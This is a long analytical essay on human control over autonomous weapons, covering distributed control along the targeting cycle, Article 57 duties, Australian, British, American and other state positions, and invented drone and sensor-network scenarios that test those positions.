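Ekelhof worked through an example in *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's law blog. An F-16 pilot has orders to attack a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a night of low cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim point, a weapons recommendation, the weather forecast and a collateral damage estimate, which is low as long as the crew takes certain precautions.

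The pilot then has little to do at each of the execution steps. Finding the target means flying to a point within range. To fix it, the pilot would normally identify the compound by sensor, but can't see through the cloud and relies on the staff who approved the target. Tracking a building takes no effort. Because the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may have permission to strike without calling headquarters. The aircraft's computer suggests the best moment, the pilot presses the release switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates using satellite signals. The pilot doesn't gather intelligence or make a legal analysis at any point.

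This comes close to the button-pressing that Article 36 refused to count as control. The pilot has been briefed, though, and expects a particular effect on a known target, so Ekelhof thought one could argue either way. She preferred to ask whether the military organisation as a whole can ensure control over the critical decisions.

Her example refutes the idea that the person who releases a weapon must personally see and judge the target, since hardly anyone calls this bomb uncontrolled. But it poses little problem for Article 36's own standard, which already included the people who plan an attack. The planners in her example knew which compound was the target, why it was military and what stood around it.

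People may call the bomb controlled because a long staff process lay behind it, or because somebody picked out this compound. Both are true of the F-16 mission, so we can't tell from it which reason matters. A soldier who sees an armed enemy across a street and fires has almost no process behind the shot, yet everyone would agree that the soldier controlled it. That suggests that picking out the particular target matters a good deal. A Harpy launched after two weeks of planning is the opposite case, with plenty of process but nobody who picked out the radar. The two sides dispute whether people control the Harpy, and the example of the bomb doesn't settle that.

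Landmines are an older example of the same kind. Soldiers choose where to lay them, sometimes after careful planning, and each mine then goes off under whoever steps on it. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, so careful placement hasn't satisfied them. But a mine stays in the ground for years and can't tell a soldier from a child. Someone on Roorda's side could fairly answer that these are the real objections, and that a weapon which flies for four hours and reacts only to military radars avoids both.

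### A weapon that finds its own coordinates

When a weapon searches for its own target, the planners' forecast of civilian harm becomes an average over the places it might strike. Suppose a search area has twelve places where the enemy might park a mobile radar. Eleven are in open fields, where a strike would kill no civilians, and the twelfth is beside a clinic, where it would kill twelve. If all the places are equally likely, the average is one death per strike, so an officer whose limit is two expected civilian deaths per strike could approve the mission. But any strike would kill either nobody or twelve people, and the officer has approved both outcomes without choosing between them. With the satellite-guided bomb, the analyst would have known where the radar was and made the estimate for that place.

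The planners can often fix this by redrawing the search area to leave out the clinic, or by waiting until the radar has moved away from it. If they would approve a strike on each place the weapon might hit, it matters much less that they don't know which one it will be, and the comparison with the bomb holds fairly well. Planners might meet this condition over a stretch of sea that holds only warships, or in an empty valley with two known radar sites. They can't meet it in a town, where the clinic could be a tent that went up yesterday, or when the targets are cars or people that could be almost anywhere. Roorda's limits on area, time and type of target help planners get closer to meeting it. He also requires them to consider how the situation may change, which is a warning that they sometimes can't.

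A second difference is who identifies the target. In the F-16 mission, people decided that the building was a military compound, and the machine only had to navigate. A searching weapon has to recognise the target itself by comparing sensor data with stored patterns. The target staff never see the object it finds, so they can't check whether it was the right one. They have to rely on engineers and testers who measured how often the weapon identifies targets correctly, perhaps in other weather and against an enemy who wasn't using decoys. Some versions of the argument rightly include designers in the chain, because otherwise nobody in it has vouched for the identification.

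The comparison may also make human control over satellite-guided bombs look better than it is. Ekelhof mentioned a hospital that insurgents use as a command centre and then leave, after which local people move back in within a week. A pilot above the clouds wouldn't see that they had returned. People who want human control over each attack could use her example to argue for a last look at the target before releasing satellite-guided bombs too, at least when the target folder is old. Most people's acceptance of a practice is evidence that they are used to it, but showing that the practice is good enough to extend takes a further argument.

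### Australia's "system of control"

Governments that favour the distributed view have mostly described what their armed forces already do. In November 2018, Australia told the other states that it wanted talks grounded in how modern militaries exercise control. Its *Australian Statement* (2018) also called a ban premature and said that uncontrolled or unpredictable systems "have no military utility". The following March, Australia submitted a paper on its "system of control", which Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) quoted as describing controls that build on one another "at all stages of their design, development, training and usage".

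The system has nine stages and can stretch over decades, from the first idea for a weapon to its use. The fullest assessment comes from Sanders (2024), in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, who served in the Australian Army as a signals officer and legal officer. She compared it with the controls on an ordinary rifle, which begin when a government decides to buy that model. The main layers in her account run in this order:

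1. The government sets priorities in white papers, strategic reviews and AI strategies, which guide what the forces buy and roughly where they may consider using it.
2. Engineers and testers establish whether the weapon performs as its designers expected. For a searching weapon they would have to test whether it recognises the right objects, and whether it calls off a strike when something else comes too close.
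3. Lawyers review it before it enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires this of every new weapon, and the campaign group took its name from that article.
4. The force trains the people who will use the weapon, so that they know how it works and what it can't do.
5. Commanders issue rules of engagement and targeting directives that say which uses they authorise.
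6. After an operation, staff evaluate what happened and pass the lessons back to every earlier stage.

Sanders concluded that if people make the right design choices and set the right limits on deployment, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. If a strike calls for a judgment that nobody can make in advance, a limit set beforehand should stop the weapon from attempting it. For example, programmers or commanders might bar it from attacking when the balance between civilian harm and military advantage depends on how the battle is going that day.

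Sanders approved of the approach but thought that Australia still had to decide what performance counts as legally good enough and which judgments people must make in real time. Testers can count how often a bullet hits at a given distance, but nobody has set an equivalent pass mark for software that identifies rocket launchers. Sanders also observed that the system mostly reframes processes that modern militaries already have. That makes it easy to adopt, but also easy to adopt without changing anything. A force could complete every layer and still field a weapon that misidentifies objects, because the framework doesn't yet define what result would make a layer fail.

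The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Australia and Lethal Autonomous Weaponry* criticised the government on related grounds. It found that Australia's position had not changed in the five years after 2018, and that the country relied too heavily on the legal review of new weapons.

Russia made a much less detailed claim at the meeting where Australia presented its paper. According to Digital Watch, Russia held that the person who plans the operation decides whether and how to use such weapons, and that existing law already limits them. The Dutch councils also place meaningful human control at the planning stage, but Russia mentioned none of Australia's layers. A government that says control lies earlier in the process could therefore mean nine stages of checks or the decisions of one officer planning the operation.

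### Britain's touchpoints

In August 2018, Britain submitted a paper called *Human Machine Touchpoints*. A touchpoint is a place where a person can influence what the weapon will do. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that archives the Geneva documents, gives the paper's subtitle as the United Kingdom's perspective on human control "over weapon development and targeting cycles". Five years earlier, Article 36 had asked ministers what their promise of human control meant. The government's answer covered both development and targeting, which is far more than the moment of firing.

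UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, reported that the paper repeated the government's view that existing international law is sufficient, from a weapon's design to its disposal, but welcomed the government's willingness to discuss how to deliver and assure human control.

The UK government took the same position in later statements. In 2023 it told the Geneva group that it builds in accountability from the first concept, through legal assessment, to the decision to deploy, which commanders make under rules of engagement. It also said that the level of human involvement will vary with the context and with what each system can do. In 2024 it said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, and that no other state should develop them either.

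The scope of Britain's apparent ban on fully autonomous weapons depends on how it defines them. Its definition covers weapons that operate without "context appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability. If careful planning can count as appropriate involvement, a Harpy launched after such planning isn't fully autonomous, although it meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Britain has in effect promised never to use a weapon without human involvement that it considers suitable. The promise would be stricter if Britain specified which contexts require human involvement at the time of the strike.

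### The American directive

The US government has been the most open about what it wants to permit. Its August 2018 paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, explains that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" reflects "a deliberate decision to permit weapons that are programmed to make 'decisions'" about targeting. US officials agreed with Roorda that machines do not have to be programmed to make legal assessments, such as whether an object is a military objective; people can make sure of that in other ways.

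The officials were explaining the 2012 edition of the Pentagon's directive, and the 2023 edition kept the phrase. Unlike the general Australian and British formulas, the directive also limits each engagement, because its time and area must fit the commander's intentions. In the example with twelve parking places, a commander who intended to hit radars in the fields would have to draw the area accordingly. But the directive lets the commander decide how narrow those intentions are, so a commander who intended to hit any radar within a hundred kilometres over nine hours could also comply.

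In *The End of the Loop*, published in a national security law journal, DiNapoli (2026), an American major, argues that the Department of Defense should keep meaningful human control of AI, a firmer standard than judgment. The wording of the Pentagon's policy may also change, since the presidential memorandum of June 2026 set a September deadline for updating it. In any new version, the rule on time and area will matter more than the famous phrase about judgment. If the Pentagon kept the phrase but loosened the rule, almost any weapon would qualify once a commander had thought about where to send it.

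## Does the law of war require control at the moment of attack?

Britain and Russia have told diplomats in Geneva that existing law limits autonomous weapons. If that law requires a person to be in control when the weapon strikes, careful planning can't make up for that person's absence. The relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also requires states to review new weapons. The United States never ratified it, but the treaty's duty to verify targets also binds states as customary law, the unwritten law that arises from their practice.

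### What Article 57 requires

Article 57, which contains the rule of precaution, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets and to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm. It also requires that an attack be called off if it turns out to be unlawful. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

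The article doesn't mention human control or a moment at which someone must exercise it, so lawyers have to infer an answer from whom the duties bind, what the attacker must verify and how long the duties last.

At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. In the University of Exeter working paper *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) finds that most state practice now rejects that limit. The British military manual places responsibility on everyone from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, provided they have some discretion in how to carry out the attack. This fits the distributed view, because the law already spreads the duties along the chain of command.

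The duty to verify targets fits less easily with control exercised earlier in the targeting cycle, because the attacker has to verify the particular thing that the weapon will hit. Sari points out that knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. International judges took a similar approach in the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general convicted over the siege of Sarajevo. The defence tried to show that attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place, but the judges rejected this and looked at who was attacked in each incident. A commander who has established only that the enemy keeps radars in an area has therefore not finished verifying the target.

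Verification also continues after a target is listed. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require the force to keep reassessing a listed target until the attack, and the Norwegian manual also requires soldiers who lose sight of a person to identify that person again. The British manual gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit moves out.

These duties require attackers to do what is feasible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had proposed that attackers "shall ensure" that their targets were military, but Britain objected that this was unrealistic, and the conference adopted the feasibility standard instead. In judging what is feasible, a commander may consider the danger to the force's own troops and the shortage of surveillance aircraft. States also differ over how sure an attacker must be. Norway's manual permits an attack if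 the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty.

Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the law allows an attack on that kind of object, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that passed these checks. A Harpy crew completes the legal task before launch, when people decide that hostile radars are military objectives and load their signals into the weapon. The Harpy then does much of the rest by gathering signals, matching them against its library and selecting one radar.

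This division is fairly safe with radars, because the Harpy reacts to the emission that makes the object hostile. Sari compares the Harpy with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets from camera images. If an operator sent such a weapon to look for mobile artillery, it would match shapes it had learned. Its verification would be only as reliable as the link between those shapes and real artillery, so it might identify a lorry carrying pipes as a target.

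### Cancelling an attack that nobody is watching

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack looks like the best legal argument for requiring human control while the attack is under way, since someone must be able to call the weapon off. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that some states and experts infer a duty of supervision from this rule. Others reply that a duty of supervision would outlaw missiles that nobody can recall after launch, which armed forces have used for decades. They also argue that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that a person watching a defence system that operates at machine speed may add little.

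The wording somewhat supports this second group. An attacker must cancel when a problem "becomes apparent", and if nobody is watching, nothing becomes apparent. Under that clause alone, a force would benefit from not looking. But the attacker must also do everything feasible to verify the target, so a commander who could easily have had a video link can't use the lack of one as an excuse. The comparison with missiles also weakens as the flight gets longer. People who fire a missile that lands in three minutes can have a fairly good idea of what it will find, but a crew that launches a Harpy for nine hours can know much less.

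### How large is one attack?

All these duties apply to an "attack", which Article 49 defines as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. The article doesn't specify when an attack begins or ends. That is clear for a rifle shot, but a drone that takes off at dawn and fires at four objects during the day could be carrying out one attack or four.

Boulanin and colleagues describe two ways to determine when an attack begins. Under the first, it begins when a person or object comes into direct danger. That could be when the weapon selects it, or as early as activation, because everything in the search area is at risk from then on. Under the second, it begins with the act that sets the violence in motion. A protocol on landmines treats laying a mine as that act, and switching on an autonomous weapon is probably the nearest equivalent. Under the first approach,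 the attack ends when the weapon runs out of ammunition, stops searching or is switched off. If the user sends the weapon a new target description in flight, that may start a new attack, which would presumably need a new legal assessment.

The American government argued in 2019 that a single firing might be only part of an attack, and that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack at all. By contrast, Sari reports that the ICRC treats each strike on a specific person or object as a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated. On this view, whoever activates the weapon must assess in advance every strike it could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active.

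### Six hours over a main road

Boulanin and colleagues suggested that states test their readings of the law on concrete scenarios. UNIDIR's *Field Manual Multi-Domain Scenario Catalogue* (2026) contains such scenarios for air, land and sea, with legal questions for each. The following case is invented.

At 06:00 a commander launches a drone carrying four missiles. It will search 100 square kilometres for eight hours and fire at two types of enemy air-defence radar, which it recognises by their signals. It cannot detect people. The staff expects it to find four radars. Each missile kills anyone within 40 metres, an area of about 0.005 square kilometres. The radars are in farmland with about two people outdoors per square kilometre, so the forecast is 0.01 deaths per strike and 0.04 for the mission.

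At 09:00 fighting reaches a town just outside the search area, and 6,000 people leave. By noon they are resting in three square kilometres of woodland along the main road, at a density of 2,000 people per square kilometre. Two of the radars have been moved into the same woodland for cover. A missile fired at either would now kill about ten people.

| | 06:00 | 12:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Search area | 100 square kilometres | 100 square kilometres |
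| Permitted targets | Two types of radar | Two types of radar |
| End of mission | 14:00 | 14:00 |
| Missiles | Four | Four |
| Expected civilian deaths from four strikes | 0.04 | About 20 |

The expected harm is now about five hundred times higher. The drone is still within every limit the staff set, and it still recognises radars correctly.

Suppose the commander would accept up to six civilian deaths to destroy one radar. (The law sets no such figure, but a commander has to stop somewhere.) If the four strikes are one attack, the average is five deaths per radar, which is within the limit. If each strike is its own attack, two would kill almost no civilians and the two in the wood would be well over the limit. The Protocol restricts this kind of averaging by forbidding attackers to treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians,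 as a single objective. The crowded wood might count as a similar concentration, though Boulanin and colleagues found that states still had to work out how the rule applies to a weapon programmed to strike several targets on one mission.

Whether anyone has broken a duty depends on what people knew or could have found out. If the commander's own side had planned the assault on the town for 09:00, the staff could have foreseen that people would flee along the road. In that case, they broke their duty at 06:00, because limiting the flight to three hours or leaving the road out of the search area would have avoided the danger.

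Suppose instead that the assault was a surprise attack by the enemy, and that a reconnaissance crew reports the crowd at 10:30. If the commander gets the report, has a radio link to the drone and lets it keep searching, they break the duty to cancel or suspend. If the report sits unread at another headquarters, the commander may not have known about the crowd, but that isn't a complete defence. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence.

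If the drone has no radio link, the commander knows about the crowd but cannot cancel the attack. The duty to cancel is then no help, and an investigator would have to examine the earlier choice of weapon, including whether a drone with a link was available that morning and whether the link would have survived enemy jamming.

In the last variation, no aircraft was free to watch the road and nobody could reasonably have predicted the exodus. If the duties ended at launch, nobody broke any of them, and about twenty people may die. Ordinary weapons can produce this result too, as when a bomber crew hits a house that a family entered a minute earlier. But the crew's information was minutes old and the drone's was six hours old, so the staff that sent the drone left far more time for the facts to change.

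States have not agreed on how old an assessment may be. Boulanin and colleagues describe a common view that the attacker must make the assessment closer to the strike if civilians are likely to be present or the situation is changing quickly. But the commander could not have used that view to decide whether eight hours was too long.

Under the ICRC's more definite reading, the user must account at activation for every reasonably foreseeable change during the mission. People flee along main roads near a front line often enough that a lawyer could call an exodus foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted this one that morning. A commander who couldn't rule one out for eight hours would have to shorten the flight or redraw the area.

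Sari thinks activation is too early to weigh civilian deaths against the value of destroying a target, because there is no target until the drone selects one at noon. In his view, the commander is still bound by the duty after launch and could meet it in three ways. The drone could send its data back to a person who makes the judgement, which is slow. It could make the judgement itself, which he thinks current AI isn't sophisticated enough to do. Or the staff could program it to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful. The invented drone can't do any of these, because it detects only radars. On this argument, the commander seems to have broken a duty simply by sending it over farmland with a main road, and so would a commander who sent a Harpy there.

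### Whether the law needs a person to do the judging

The dispute over timing is tied to one over who may make the judgement. Boulanin and colleagues found that some states and experts treat the law of war as a set of rules about effects, under which a force may use any mixture of people and machines if the results are lawful. Others believe that the law also requires people to make the judgement, however good the machines become.

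The ICRC is in the second group. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that forces already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a supervisor, but warns that states are loosening those constraints. Sari explains the ICRC's legal position this way: the status of a person or object often depends on context and values that a stored target description can't capture, so a decision on whether an attack is lawful "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Since nobody intervenes after activation, people must make that decision beforehand. The ICRC's proposed limits on targets, area and duration would make it realistic for a person to do so.

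The ICRC, the institution best known for defending human judgement in war, therefore places that judgement at launch. This is closer to the distributed view than slogans about human control suggest, although the ICRC's limits are much stricter than a requirement for "careful planning".

Sari argues that the ICRC's position undermines itself. If only people may verify a target, and the target doesn't exist until the machine picks it, then no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states don't. Sari's objection gets stronger as the area the weapon covers gets larger, busier and more varied. But in a stretch of sea where the staff has confirmed that every radar belongs to an enemy warship, the user has in effect checked each possible target before launch, and it seems pedantic to insist that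 verification hasn't happened.

Sari concludes that the rules require a competent analysis, and that nothing in Article 57 reserves it for people. An attacker in doubt must treat a person as a civilian, and a machine that holds fire below a set level of confidence follows that rule. He also notes that the French text of the Protocol uses *ceux qui* ("those who") for those planning an attack, a phrase not confined to natural persons. This is weak evidence, since the drafters in the 1970s were probably not thinking about software. The drafting history supports him better, because the ICRC explained that it had proposed flexible wording so that states could fit the rule to their own forces.

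He still requires people to check a target if they can feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. The machine may do the whole job only where it is reliable enough and the gain from using it outweighs the likely harm to civilians. He doubts that current systems can weigh civilian deaths, so for now people will have to stay involved wherever civilians might be, unless the weapon breaks off the attack.

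Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, define human control narrowly, as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement. This excludes everything people do beforehand. They find no explicit rule in the law of war that requires such control, and they accept for the sake of argument that machines could follow the rules at least as well as soldiers do.

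They object that the law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to. They cite George Orwell, who held his fire in the Spanish Civil War when an enemy soldier ran past holding up his trousers, though shooting would have been legal. A machine that fires at every lawful target would remove this freedom, and with it the chance that the target is spared. They think the principle of humanity, which lawyers use to fill gaps in the rules, gives some legal support to human control, and that human rights law gives more. But they acknowledge that deriving duties from general principles is risky. When the ICRC tried in its 2009 guidance to derive a duty to use the least harmful means against lawful targets, key states and commentators largely rejected it.

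The argument is strongest for weapons that target people. It is weaker for weapons that target radars, because a radar doesn't evoke pity, although its crew may be beside it. The argument also overlooks restraint earlier in the targeting process. When the North Atlantic Council forbids a lawful attack on a bridge so that refugees can use it, its members are exercising the same freedom to hold back. But they can't do this for one half-dressed man, because they will never see him.

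Those who think the law can't settle the matter alone have a good case. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that the law gives no general answer on how people and machines must share the work, and that states will answer differently depending on their starting view of the law. But they found that using a weapon whose effects the user can't foresee, or can't limit as the law requires, would most likely be unlawful whoever makes the judgement. That would rule out launching the drone over the main road for eight hours if the staff had no idea who might use the road.

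### What states said in May 2025

At an online consultation on 28 May 2025, the chair of the Geneva group, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked states whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control less directly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. He also asked which circumstances should determine how much control is needed and when. Varella (2025) summarised the replies for Reaching Critical Will in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*.

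| Speaker | Is direct control always needed? | What the speaker added |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | No | People will mostly exercise control before the weapon selects and engages |
| Australia | No | The level depends on the context and the weapon |
| France | No | People set the mission's limits and monitor reliability; some situations need more direct control |
| Russia | No | Limits on targets, time, area and scale can serve, and each state should choose its methods |
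| Austria | Control is always needed, including at engagement | Indirect control differs in quality and isn't simply earlier control |
| United States | No direct answer recorded | Control is one way of complying with the law among several |
| ICRC | Not direct physical control at all times | People must keep control over the weapon's effects, through prohibitions and restrictions |
| Human Rights Watch | Control should come at the time of attack, "not long before" | It is unclear what "direct" and "indirect" mean |

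The German and Australian answers would allow the hypothetical drone if the staff had set sensible limits at 06:00, but they don't specify how long such limits stay sensible. France came closer to addressing this because it wanted limits on time and space, an operator who monitors the weapon's reliability, and a way to deactivate it where feasible. However, an operator who monitored only reliability would have noticed nothing at noon, because the drone was working perfectly while the situation on the road had changed.

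Human Rights Watch argued that the person using a weapon must judge proportionality at the time of the specific attack, and that a kill switch is useful only if the operator has enough time to use it. Judging at that point could catch a mistake about the target, as long as someone could see it. Ireland suggested that weapons in places with few civilians, such as the open sea, might need less direct control than weapons in cities. Human Rights Watch objected to letting the context decide the level of control. In its view, a force should first ask how much control it can exercise, and then whether that is enough for the place. This would stop a commander from deciding at dawn that a road is quiet and then leaving a drone to operate there unsupervised, but it might also rule out some uses at sea that worry few people.

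The United States and Australia denied that any treaty or customary rule separately requires human control. Australia supported the chair's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as a compromise, but the United States opposed it and wanted the group to spell out existing rules and practical measures instead. Britain agreed that the law doesn't expressly require control but thought that nobody could comply with the law without control, because people must be able to make informed judgements and limit a weapon's effects.

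Austria thought Article 57 already came close to the idea of human control, because the article links control to predictability. Austria added that states don't have to find a new rule in existing law. They wrote new law on cluster munitions to prevent humanitarian harm, and Austria told the American delegation that it was states' job to do so again.

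## Does the distributed view make sense of autonomy spread over a network?

The drone over the main road searched for radars, matched their signals and fired its own missiles, so disagreements about it concern a single machine. Armed forces have begun to divide these jobs among separate machines. Lattice, a program from the American company Anduril, combines data from many sensors to detect, track and classify objects. Sari quotes Anduril's claim that Lattice connects thousands of sensors and weapons.

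In such a network, a drone might find a vehicle, a program at headquarters might classify it as a rocket launcher, another program might pair it with a weapon, and a munition might destroy it. None of these machines is an autonomous weapon on its own. The drone is unarmed and the two programs can't hit anything. The munition flies to the coordinates it receives, much like the satellite-guided bomb that Ekelhof's F-16 pilot dropped through the clouds. But if nobody steps in, the four machines together have identified, selected and engaged a target.

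Autonomy spread over a network is the best case for the distributed view. Most of the choosing happens in the classifier and the pairing program. Following the whole process leads to both, but asking only who controls the weapon when it strikes leads to the munition, where the least choosing happens.

### Where does the weapon end?

From November 2024, the draft definition under discussion in Geneva described an autonomous weapon as an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. According to a UN transcript, one delegation objected that this could imply that a single physical unit must contain all the functions. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, changed the phrase to "functionally integrated combination", and the draft of June 2026 keeps the idea. Sari takes the wording to mean that the weapon, its other components or both may perform the autonomous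 functions. On that reading, the network is an autonomous weapon even though none of its parts is, so it is no longer quite fair to say that the definition can't cover networks.

It is still hard to say which parts of such a network belong to the weapon. Armed forces generally define a weapon system as the weapon plus whatever is directly necessary for it to work, which can include sensors, computers and communications links. But the classifier at headquarters may serve drones and artillery on the same day, and it may use satellite images from another service. A lawyer who counts all of this as part of the weapon has to review much of the headquarters, while one who counts none of it reviews only a munition that follows coordinates and finds nothing unusual.

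The label "autonomous" also depends heavily on one step, the decision to engage. Puscas (2022), in the UNIDIR study *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, does not count a system as autonomous if it classifies a target and then leaves an operator to decide whether to engage. An army can therefore turn an autonomous weapon into a decision-support system by adding an approval button, and back again by removing it, without changing the classifier. Under the distributed view, the same questions about the classifier arise in both cases.

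### Software that never fires

Ekelhof thought people neglect decision-support software because they assume that a human will make the real decision, catch the machine's mistakes and answer for the result. In her view, software like Project Maven's can be "just as influential" as software that releases a weapon.

Sari's description of target selection as a series of filters, each removing candidates, helps to explain why. Suppose drones film 1,000 vehicles in a day. The classifier passes 40 to an officer as possible rocket launchers, and the officer approves 10. The software has then removed 960 vehicles and the officer 30.

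The kinds of mistake the officer can catch matter more than the numbers. If the classifier has labelled a lorry as a launcher, the lorry is among the 40 pictures and a careful officer may notice. But if the software has discarded film of a family climbing into the vehicle ten minutes earlier, the officer has no reason to ask for it. Ekelhof described an American intelligence project that looks for mobile missile launchers and alerts analysts when one changes from a harmless posture to a threatening one. Engineers first had to teach the program what "normal" looked like, so analysts who respond to an alert are relying on the engineers' idea of normal.

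Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, distinguishes descriptive, predictive and prescriptive uses of this software. A descriptive tool might map every vehicle in a valley, a predictive tool might forecast where a launcher will be at dusk, and a prescriptive tool might recommend a particular munition. The recommendation comes closest to making the decision, but the officer knows it is a recommendation and can question it. The map looks like fact, so its mistakes may be more likely to go uncorrected.

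Ekelhof did not think the influence was always bad. Staff who use a program to go through unwatched drone footage may discover things about a target that they would otherwise never learn, and this could increase their control.

Her argument about influence is convincing, but the strike is also important because nobody can correct it afterwards, whereas people can still correct a bad map before the strike. Her point does suggest that a person at the last step needs some information about the target that hasn't passed through the same software as everything else on the screen.

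### When people and machines share the choosing

Bode, a professor of international relations, goes further than Ekelhof's warning that early decisions limit later ones. She prefers the word "agency", meaning the ability to make choices and act, to "control". She argues that when people work with such software, this ability arises from the way they and the software work together and no longer belongs to people alone. She calls this distributed agency. Depending on the arrangement, most of the choosing may stay with people or move to the machine.

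Bode criticises a common military way of thinking, in which people sit at the top and give each task to whichever person or machine does it best. A 2018 British concept note used this principle to decide which tasks to automate. Bode objects that people's strengths and weaknesses change when their work changes. If a machine takes over searching, the person is left to watch the machine, and people are bad at staying alert.

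Suppose an analyst has used a launcher classifier for three months and now spends most of her time on the places it flags. Each month, engineers retrain it on the pictures she has confirmed, so the new version reflects habits of hers that the old version helped form. When she nominates a launcher as a target, there is no clear answer to whether she or the software found it.

Distributed agency differs from the distributed view, and the two ideas can conflict. The distributed view holds that many people share control over a strike. Bode claims that machines now do some of the choosing, which may leave those people with less control than they appear to have on the organisation chart. She is especially worried about networks, in which many people deal with many systems at once. Her example is Project Convergence, a series of US Army experiments with soldiers, robots and AI. If each exchange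 shifts a little of the choice to the machine, the room for human choice may shrink greatly overall. Putting a person at the end may then be only "ornamental", though that person is still likely to get the blame.

Commanders could also use talk of machine agency as an excuse, by saying that the software had chosen. Bode doesn't intend this. She stresses that the software's features reflect its designers' choices and values, and she wants armed forces to protect human judgement. Still, an investigator should translate her term back into particular people and the decisions they made or failed to make.

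### One network in four set-ups

An invented network can show how much the arrangement of people matters. A brigade is defending a valley against mobile rocket launchers. Six reconnaissance drones film the valley. A classifier at headquarters labels what they see and gives each label a score between 0 and 1. The commander has ruled that nothing below 0.9 counts as a launcher. A pairing program matches each launcher with one of twelve munitions circling overhead. A watch officer at a screen can press a button to call off any munition until ten seconds before impact.

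The brigade could run the same equipment in four ways:

- **Each strike:** the programs propose a strike, and the watch officer looks at a live picture and approves or refuses it.
- **Target list:** at 06:00 the staff approve nine launchers that the drones photographed overnight, and the network strikes them during the day.
- **Category and area:** the commander authorises strikes on two types of launcher anywhere in the valley until 14:00, and nobody approves them individually.
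- **Retasking:** the commander gives the same authority, but the network may also redirect any drone or munition in the air, including eight munitions that a neighbouring brigade has lent it.

Except when approving each strike, the watch officer's screen shows only a map of the drones and munitions.

| Function | Set-up | Who set the criterion? | Who can change it? | Who can stop it? | What does that person know? |
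|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Each strike, target list, category and area | Engineers set up the sensors; the commander drew the search area | The commander can redraw the area | Drone operators, by recalling the drones | What the cameras show live |
| Detect | Retasking | Engineers also wrote the rule that sends drones back to doubtful objects | Only the engineers | Drone operators, by taking over the flying | Where the drones are going, but not why |
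| Classify | Each strike | Engineers chose the training pictures; the commander set the minimum score | The commander can change the score | The watch officer, by rejecting a label | The live picture, the label and the score |
| Classify | Target list | The same people, plus the staff who checked nine pictures | The staff can shorten the list | The watch officer, by calling off a munition | How the nine launchers looked overnight |
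| Classify | Category and area, retasking | Engineers and the commander | The commander can raise the score or drop a type | The watch officer, by halting the whole classifier | How often the classifier was right in tests |
| Pair | Each strike | Engineers wrote the matching rules | The watch officer can pick another munition | The watch officer | The proposed munition and the expected civilian harm |
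| Pair | Target list | The staff matched munitions to targets at 06:00 | The staff | The watch officer | The morning's plan |
| Pair | Category and area | Engineers wrote the rules; the commander ranked the two types | The commander can change the ranking | The watch officer | The average harm expected across the valley |
| Pair | Retasking | Engineers wrote the rules; both commanders agreed the ranking | Both commanders, together | Each brigade's watch officer, for its own munitions | Where those munitions are heading |
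| Strike | Each strike | The watch officer, who approved this launcher | The watch officer | The watch officer | This launcher and what is around it now |
| Strike | Target list | The staff, who approved these nine | The staff | The watch officer | What stood near the launcher overnight |
| Strike | Category and area | The commander, who set types, area and hours | The commander | The watch officer | That a munition is diving at something labelled a launcher |
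| Strike | Retasking | The commander, within the agreement between the brigades | Both commanders, together | The watch officer of the brigade that owns the munition | That a munition has changed course and is diving |

In every set-up a watch officer can stop the strike, so a government could truthfully tell other states that "an operator can always intervene" in any of them. But the officer's knowledge shrinks from a live view of one launcher and its surroundings to the fact that a munition has changed course. An officer who knows only that has no reason to stop the strike.

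Puscas describes three practical kinds of control, which people exercise over the weapon's settings, over the place where they use it, and through what they do while it operates. The brigade's minimum score and target types are controls over settings, its search area is a control over place, and the button is a control during use. Puscas values the operator's screen because it lets people step in when events depart from the plan, but only if they can use it well and are trained to do so. Under retasking, the brigade keeps much of its control over settings and place but has very little over events during use.

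Retasking also splits the power to stop a strike. Suppose the neighbouring brigade's munition turns towards a launcher beside a village. That brigade's watch officer can recall the munition but has never studied the village, which the first brigade's watch officer may know well. Together they can prevent the strike, provided one telephones the other in time.

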